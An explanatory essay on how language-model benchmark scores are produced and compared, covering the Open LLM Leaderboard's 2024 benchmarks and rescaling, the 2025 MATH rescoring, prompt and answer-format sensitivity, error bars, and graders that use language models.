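Hugging Face replaced the leaderboard's benchmarks in June 2024. Models had reached the human baseline on HellaSwag, MMLU and ARC, and some had probably trained on test questions. The new benchmarks were MMLU-Pro, a harder MMLU with up to ten options per question; GPQA, science questions at PhD level; MuSR, logic puzzles of about 1,000 words; the hardest competition problems from MATH; IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions; and BBH, 23 difficult tasks.

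The first leaderboard used one fixed version of the harness, which kept its scores comparable with one another. But EleutherAI kept changing tasks and metrics, so anyone using a newer version got different scores from the leaderboard's. For version 2, Hugging Face worked with EleutherAI, particularly Hailey Schoelkopf, to update the harness. They spent a couple of weeks checking tasks and outputs by hand, and wrote separate configuration files for the leaderboard's tasks. Hugging Face was also preparing automatic tests to catch any later change in the results.

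The harness also gained support for chat templates. Developers train chat models on conversations in which special markers show who is speaking. A template puts a benchmark question into that format, so the input resembles the model's training data.

The other major change was to the average that determines the ranking. A model that guesses scores about 50% on a two-option test, 25% on a four-option test and 0% where it has to write out a number. Hugging Face therefore moved each scale so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect result as 100:

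rescaled score = 100 × (raw score − guessing score) ÷ (100 − guessing score)

Scores below the guessing level count as 0. Hugging Face calls the results "normalized", but the method has nothing to do with length normalization. Its post gives two models as an example, one of which wins on raw scores and the other after rescaling:

| | Written answers | Two options, raw | Two options, rescaled | Raw average | Rescaled average |
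|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 52 | 4 | 26 | 2 |
| Model B | 10 | 40 | 0 | 25 | 5 |

Model A's lead came entirely from a test on which neither model did noticeably better than guessing. (The post prints 0 and about 1 for the rescaled two-option scores. The formula gives 4 and 0, and the ranking still reverses.)

Rescaling also changes how much each benchmark weighs in the average. One raw point is worth two rescaled points on a two-option test, but only 1.1 on a ten-option test. Rescaling can also change which benchmarks look hardest. By raw averages they were MATH and MMLU-Pro, but after rescaling they were MATH and GPQA, because most models had scored close to chance on GPQA. For example, Llama 3 70B Instruct's rescaled GPQA score of 4.92 corresponds to a raw accuracy of about 29%.

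Some benchmarks, such as MuSR, have no single guessing score because their parts have different numbers of options. MuSR's parts have two, three and five. In *Raw results to normalized results*, a maintainer told Ilyasch2, who had been unable to reproduce the published MuSR scores, that each part is rescaled separately and the results are then averaged. Raw scores of 60% with two options, 50% with three and 15% with five become 20, 25 and 0, for an average of 15.

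Hugging Face normalized MMLU-Pro scores as if every question had ten options, but ekurtic pointed out in *Normalization for MMLU-Pro doesn't make sense* that about 17% of the questions have between three and nine. The expected score from guessing is therefore between 10.2% and 14%, which normalizes to between 0.2 and 4.4 points instead of 0. The maintainers agreed that ten was not exact but kept it for consistency. The error gives all models nearly the same small bonus, so it should rarely affect the ranking.

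### Rescoring MATH

For the MATH problems, a model had to end with a fixed sentence, "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." The prompt showed it five examples. In October 2024, ChuckMcSneed reported in *Re-evaluate Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct* that the Alibaba model scored suspiciously low. A maintainer replied that answers in any other form didn't count, even if they were mathematically correct, and that this rule followed Minerva, an earlier Google project on mathematical reasoning.

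Four months later Hugging Face dropped that policy. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025), published on February 14, describes errors at three stages:

- **Finding the answer.** The old code missed the 5 in "Concluding he has \boxed{5} cars", because the fixed sentence was absent.
- **Reading it.** It could not interpret "100%", many intervals or matrices.
- **Comparing it with the reference.** It treated 1/3 and 0.333333 as different, and also "k = 1" and 1.

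Hugging Face replaced the old code with Math-Verify, its own program for checking mathematical answers, and rescored all 3,751 models submitted since June 2024. On average, models were credited with 61 more of the 1,324 problems, or 4.66 points, but the gains varied widely. Scores for Alibaba's Qwen models more than doubled, and those for DeepSeek's models almost tripled because they usually put their answers in a box. Nvidia's AceMath models rose to the top of the MATH ranking. The first four places in the overall ranking stayed the same, but many models rose by 200 places or more.

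A MATH score should mainly reflect mathematical ability, but under the old rule, format evidently mattered more for some model families. The rule did have some justification, since the examples showed the required sentence and a program that reads a model's output may need an exact format.

Biderman and colleagues report that some developers fine-tuned models specifically to match the leaderboard's format, such as the separator tokens in particular versions of the harness, without improving the abilities that the benchmarks are meant to measure. They give no names or numbers, so it is unclear how common this was. The MATH rescoring suggests that a Qwen model trained only to end with the right sentence might have doubled its score.

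### After the leaderboard

On March 14, 2025, a month after the rescoring, burtenshaw announced on Hugging Face that the leaderboard was retired. He or she recommended several others, starting with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by which answers people prefer. One commenter objected that independent developers no longer had anywhere to compare their own models with others. Hugging Face's *OpenEvals* page lists the project as archived, with more than 11,000 models evaluated since 2023.

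Hugging Face now lets anyone add results to a model's page. According to Hugging Face's *Evaluate on the Hub*, badges show whether a score is verified, comes from the community or belongs to a benchmark's leaderboard. This brings back scores from many different set-ups, though each is labelled with its source.

EveryEvalEver, a project to store evaluation results in one shared format, addresses the same problem. Its researchers reran models on tasks from the HELM leaderboard, converted their scores and the official ones to that format, and compared them. The scores mostly matched, according to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*.

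## The paper on lessons from evaluating language models

The disputes over MMLU and DROP were about scoring code. EleutherAI had already met a related difficulty with the wording of prompts. In 2021 Adam Shimi suggested trying different few-shot prompts on GPT-3, hoping to see larger models cope with a wider variety of them. He wrote a set of prompts for SST, a test in which a model judges whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. EleutherAI published the results in a short post, with means in percent and standard deviations as fractions:

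| Model | Mean accuracy (%) | Standard deviation, as printed | In percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 51.9 | 0.0368 | 3.7 |
| Babbage | 69.4 | 0.0840 | 8.4 |
| Curie | 67.4 | 0.0807 | 8.1 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 63.0 | 0.0522 | 5.2 |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 56.5 | 0.0684 | 6.8 |

The GPT-2 models did so badly that the post calls their results "basically useless". The other models' results gave Shimi's idea little support. Babbage beat the larger Curie, the smaller GPT-Neo beat the larger one, and the spread between prompts generally grew with accuracy.

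Which prompts worked best was almost uncorrelated across models. This surprised the post's author, who had expected models with the same or similar training data to do well on the same prompts, and some prompts to work better than others for all models.

Ada's result may not show which prompt works best for it. SST has two answers, so guessing gives about 50%, and Ada scored 51.9%. Its best prompt may have come out ahead by luck, which wouldn't carry over to another model. Babbage and Curie provide better evidence because they scored well above chance and their scores varied by about eight points between prompts. If the same prompt worked best for both, the results should have shown it.

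If the finding holds, any single prompt favors some models arbitrarily. BigScience, a large research collaboration, responded by running many prompts per task on a modified copy of the harness and reporting the distribution of scores. The original harness later incorporated that feature, but Biderman and colleagues wrote in 2024 that few others had adopted the practice.

### The Key Problem

*Lessons from the Trenches* traces many such difficulties to what it calls the Key Problem. People can express one idea in many ways, so a grader has to decide whether a model's answer means the same as the reference answer. The best automatic tools for making that decision are language models, which are also what the test is meant to measure.

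Testers can get round this problem in three ways. People can grade the answers, which is slow and expensive. A program can compare the texts by counting shared words or asking another language model, but word counts miss paraphrases and models used as judges have their own biases. Testers can also restrict the answers to make them easy to check, using multiple-choice options, a number in a fixed place or code that has to pass tests. The harness mostly relies on restricting answers, which makes the test less like the way people use the models.

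The 2024 version of the paper describes the harness at length in the main text and presents its experiments near the end as case studies. The May 2026 revision moves the comparison of answer formats earlier and the harness's design to an appendix, which also repeats the recommendations as a checklist. It focuses mainly on whether two scores can be compared at all, and has little on whether a benchmark measures the ability it is named after.

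### One benchmark in two formats

For that comparison, Biderman and colleagues ran five models on the same questions without solved examples, changing only the prompt and the continuations to score. These are the raw accuracies in percent:

| Model | ARC-Challenge, cloze | ARC-Challenge, letter | MMLU, letter | MMLU, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 38.0 | 26.6 | 24.5 | 27.6 |
| Falcon-7B | 40.2 | 25.9 | 25.4 | 29.1 |
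| Llama-2-7B | 43.5 | 42.8 | 41.3 | 39.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 50.1 | 72.4 | 58.6 | 48.3 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 56.7 | 81.3 | 67.1 | 59.7 |

The letter format raised Mixtral's ARC-Challenge score by almost 25 points and lowered GPT-NeoX's to roughly chance. GPT-NeoX scored 38.0% in the cloze format, well above the 25% expected from guessing, so it could probably pick out some of the correct answers but couldn't match them to their letters.

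Mixtral beats Mistral-7B in every column, but a reader who compared Mistral's letter score from one report with Mixtral's cloze score from another would wrongly conclude that the smaller model was almost 16 points ahead. This mistake would be easy to make because Mixtral's developers didn't say which format they used for ARC-Challenge. Biderman and colleagues could not reproduce the published score with the cloze format, while the letter format gave consistent results.

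MMLU's creators averaged a model's score over all questions, but other testers average its subject scores. If a model gets 90% on a subject with 100 questions and 50% on one with 900, the first method gives 54% and the second 70%.

All five models date from 2022 and 2023, and the revision kept them, along with harness version 0.4.2. But newer models still show the effect. In *Models Know Models Best*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models from the Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Mistral families on eight benchmarks. Without solved examples, the average score on ARC-Challenge was 77.8% in the letter format and 41.5% in the cloze format. On HellaSwag, the average was 34.4% in the letter format and 70.8% in the cloze format.

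In these results, the better format depends much more on the task than on the model. Questions such as "Which of the following…" only make sense when the model can see the options, while the answer in HellaSwag is a natural continuation of a text, which is what models learn to predict in training. Giving the models up to ten solved examples narrowed the gap between formats but often did not close it. Lee and colleagues therefore trained a small classifier to pick a format for each question. This improves the models' performance, but testers must also describe the classifier before anyone can reproduce the score.

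### Why model trainers come first

People who publish scores have reasons to avoid comparing models carefully. They can save computing time by copying a competitor's published score instead of rerunning its model. Developers also gain from choosing the prompt that suits their own model, and they can place higher in a public ranking by tuning to its format.

EleutherAI expects readers to keep comparing numbers across papers, so the harness's default prompts follow common practice among people who train language models or, if there is none, the benchmark's official code.

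The paper's appendix describes a different order, in which the harness is meant to match the paper that introduced the benchmark or, for an older dataset, the first paper that turned it into a prompted task. The two rules can conflict when trainers depart from a benchmark's original method.

Copying the evaluation habits of people who train models may also entrench those habits. The standard ARC file still uses the cloze format from the GPT-3 paper, although Meta reported Llama 3's ARC-Challenge score in the letter format. When thousands of people run a default, it becomes agreed practice partly because it is the default. Biderman and colleagues can answer that version numbers identify each variant and that changing the format takes two lines. This helps users who read the configuration file, but most readers of a results table see only the benchmark's name.

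The recommendations address that gap:

- Publish the evaluation code with the exact prompts, or at least the prompts.
- Don't optimize prompts for one model, and disclose how much prompt engineering went into the test.
- Don't copy scores from other papers unless the same code produced them. Mark any copied score clearly.
- Publish the model's outputs, so that others can rescore them even after a company withdraws the model.
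- Read a small batch of outputs before running the full test.
- Test for statistical significance, and repeat runs with different random seeds or solved examples where possible.

Reading a few outputs would probably have exposed the DROP fault early, since the invented passages after each answer were plain to see.

### What an error bar covers

The harness prints a standard error beside most scores. It treats a benchmark's questions as a sample from all the similar questions that its creators could have written. For an accuracy p on n questions, the standard error is

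√(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

and about 1.96 standard errors on either side give a 95% interval. GPT-NeoX scored 38.0% on ARC-Challenge's 1,172 questions. The standard error is √(0.38 × 0.62 ÷ 1,172), or 1.42 percentage points, so the interval is about ±2.8 points. On MMLU, with 14,042 questions, it is only about ±0.7.

This interval accounts for chance in which questions are in the test, but not for the effect of the prompt or format. Mixtral's two ARC-Challenge intervals are more than 19 points apart, although both come from the same questions.

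A model that samples its answers at random may get a question right in one run and wrong in the next, which adds another source of error to its score. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, and the model always gets half of them right and has an even chance on each of the others. Its expected score is 75%, with a standard error of 1.37 percentage points for one run. Averaging ten runs reduces the standard error to 0.87 points, because the random variation in the answers partly cancels out. More runs can't bring it below 0.79 points, because the remaining error comes from the choice of questions, which stays the same in every run.

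Treating the ten runs as 10,000 independent questions gives a standard error of 0.43 points, half the correct figure. Grouping all the answers to the same question into a cluster corrects this. Questions that share a reading passage need the same treatment. *evalci* (2026), which presents a statistics library for evaluation results, reports that clustered standard errors can be more than three times the usual ones. A 2026 analysis by Messing found that typical evaluation programs understate standard errors by 40 to 60%, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026).

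*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing two models by the difference between their scores on each question. Suppose model A gets 800 of 1,000 questions right and model B gets 780. If a tester treats the scores as independent, the two-point difference has a standard error of 1.8 points and could easily be chance. But suppose the models' results differ on only 60 questions, with A right on 40 and B right on the other 20. The standard error is then 0.8 points, and A's lead is statistically significant. This calculation requires each model's result on every question, which is another reason to publish outputs.

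### Log-likelihoods and generated answers

A more basic criticism is that the option with the highest log-likelihood may not be the answer that the model would write. Lyu, Wu and Aji (2024), in *Beyond Probabilities*, compared three ways of getting an answer from ten models: the most probable letter, the most probable full option, and free generation. Alham Fikri Aji is also an author of *Lessons from the Trenches*. These are some of their MMLU results in percent, where agreement means choosing the same option as the generated answer:

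| Model | Agreement, letter | Agreement, full option | Accuracy, generated | Accuracy, letter | Accuracy, full option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-1-7B | 25.2 | 23.9 | 37.1 | 24.8 | 29.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 43.5 | 64.9 | 52.8 | 38.5 | 59.7 |
| LLaMA-2-7B-chat | 81.4 | 53.9 | 40.0 | 41.3 | 46.3 |
| LLaMA-2-70B-chat | 84.5 | 71.6 | 55.5 | 56.6 | 61.2 |

Two scoring methods can give a model similar accuracy even when they pick different answers to many questions. LLaMA-2-70B-chat's scores by letter and by generation were within about a point of each other, but the two methods picked different options on 15.5% of the questions. Chat models were generally more consistent than base models, and the largest one reached 93.4% by letter on Belebele, a reading test.

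Biderman and colleagues largely accept the criticism. They write that generation may be the better guide to performance in practice, particularly for chatbots. But they defend log-likelihoods by arguing that small models and base models often can't produce a usable answer, even when their probabilities show that they have learned something. This seems right for LLaMA-1-7B. Its generated answers are a poor standard for judging the other two methods, so the low agreement doesn't show which method is at fault.

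Log-likelihoods also allow finer measures than accuracy. One is the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the correct answer.

The defense doesn't work for commercial models whose interfaces hide log-probabilities, and scoring their generated text brings back the Key Problem. Biderman and colleagues call the usual patterns for extracting answers highly imperfect, since a pattern may favor models that write in the expected form. Publishing code and outputs lets others check for this bias but doesn't remove it.

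### Reasoning models and multiple choice

Multiple choice has a further weakness with models that reason at length before answering, because the options themselves contain clues. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks and varied whether the models saw the options before, after or instead of reasoning freely about the question. They measure the benefit of the options with a formula that can be written as

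E = A − [F + (1 − F) ÷ k]

where A is accuracy with the options in view, F is accuracy without them and k is the number of options. The part in brackets credits the model with lucky guesses on the questions it couldn't answer freely. With four options, a model that scores 60% freely would reach 70% by guessing on the rest. If it actually scores 90% with options, E is 20 points.

Models above roughly 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning, and the gap was larger for reasoning models. Some of this gap may come from the grading, because Raman and colleagues checked free answers with fixed rules, which can reject a correct paraphrase. But they also found that the options alone contained clues. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge with two options per question, all but one of the reasoning models scored above 80% without seeing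 the question.

Adding options or making them harder doesn't reliably solve this. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model to pick the correct option without being shown the question. It scored 39% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing gives about 10%. GPT-4 Turbo had written many of MMLU-Pro's extra wrong options, which may have made them easier to recognize.

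Raman and colleagues found that multiple choice remained a good guide to free-text performance if the model did its reasoning before it saw the options. This works best with models whose reasoning the tester can switch off for the final choice, because other models can start reasoning again once the options appear.

### Language models as graders

Chandak and colleagues prefer to drop the answer options. In their method, answer matching, the model answers freely and a second model checks whether the answer means the same as the reference. This is the second way around the Key Problem, but the checking model doesn't have to judge correctness without a reference.

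They tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter model's answers to hard MATH problems, which a rule-based program can check. Scott's π measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

| Method | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| Answer matching, DeepSeek-V3 | 0.98 |
| Answer matching, Qwen3 1.7B | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as judge, without the reference | 0.72 |
| Judging each option separately | 0.43 |
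| Multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Cloze | 0.07 |

A very small model given the reference answer agreed with the rule-based check far better than a much larger model without it. On MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, recent matching models agreed with human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other. The striking cloze result comes from a single instruction-tuned model on problems that need several steps of working, and the cloze format leaves no room for that working.

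Answer matching thus weakens the Key Problem considerably for short factual answers. It works only if a question has one correct answer and makes sense without its options. Filtering for such questions removed more than half of the two datasets. Answer matching also doesn't suit translation or summaries, and Chandak and colleagues didn't test whether a model could get undeserved credit by giving vague or multiple answers.

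The choice of grader also matters for the 2021 finding about prompts. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave seven instruction-tuned models 12 differently worded prompts per benchmark. With log-likelihood scoring, the rankings of the four open models on ARC-Challenge under different prompts had an average correlation of 0.30. The average was 0.92 when a model graded generated answers against the reference. The score of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% across prompts with log-likelihood scoring, but hardly changed when a model did the grading.

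Much of the apparent sensitivity to prompts therefore came from the scoring, but some of it remained when people graded a sample of the answers. They gave the same verdict for all 12 prompts on only 73% of the questions, though the changes mostly canceled out in the averages. On MATH, careful rules for comparing expressions gave rankings as stable as the model grader's, so the benefit comes from recognizing equivalent answers and doesn't require a language model.

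It is less clear whether multiple choice also distorts rankings. Several models changed rank considerably when Chandak and colleagues switched to free answers. But *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found that six commercial chatbots kept the same order on 150 news questions when the options were removed, although their scores dropped. That test covered one day's news and used models with search, so it is a narrow exception.

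### Reporting standards and agents

A common format makes it easier to follow the recommendation to publish code and outputs. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes the shared format behind the EveryEvalEver project. EleutherAI's Stella Biderman is one of the paper's senior authors. Each record gives who ran a test, how they accessed the model, which settings they used and what the metric means, and can include every prompt and output. A converter turns harness logs into these records. By May 2026 the collection covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, from sources in 31 formats.

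The collection keeps conflicting results side by side. It treats both MMLU scores for LLaMA-65B as valid, and the settings stored with them show why they differ. The project also accepts incomplete records, because a stricter rule would exclude many existing results. Readers can at least see that a setting is missing, but nobody can recover it if the original tester never wrote it down.

Agents are models that carry out tasks over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line, and evaluating them requires longer records. The log-likelihood of a fixed answer is a poor measure of whether an agent can repair a program, so testers usually check the outcome, for example by running the program's tests. The result can also depend on the tools and the environment, so Batzner and colleagues store the agent's tool calls and the configuration of its environment along with the score.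 *Evaluation Cards* (2026) extends reporting to commitments made before the test, changes made while it runs, and criteria for repeating it later.
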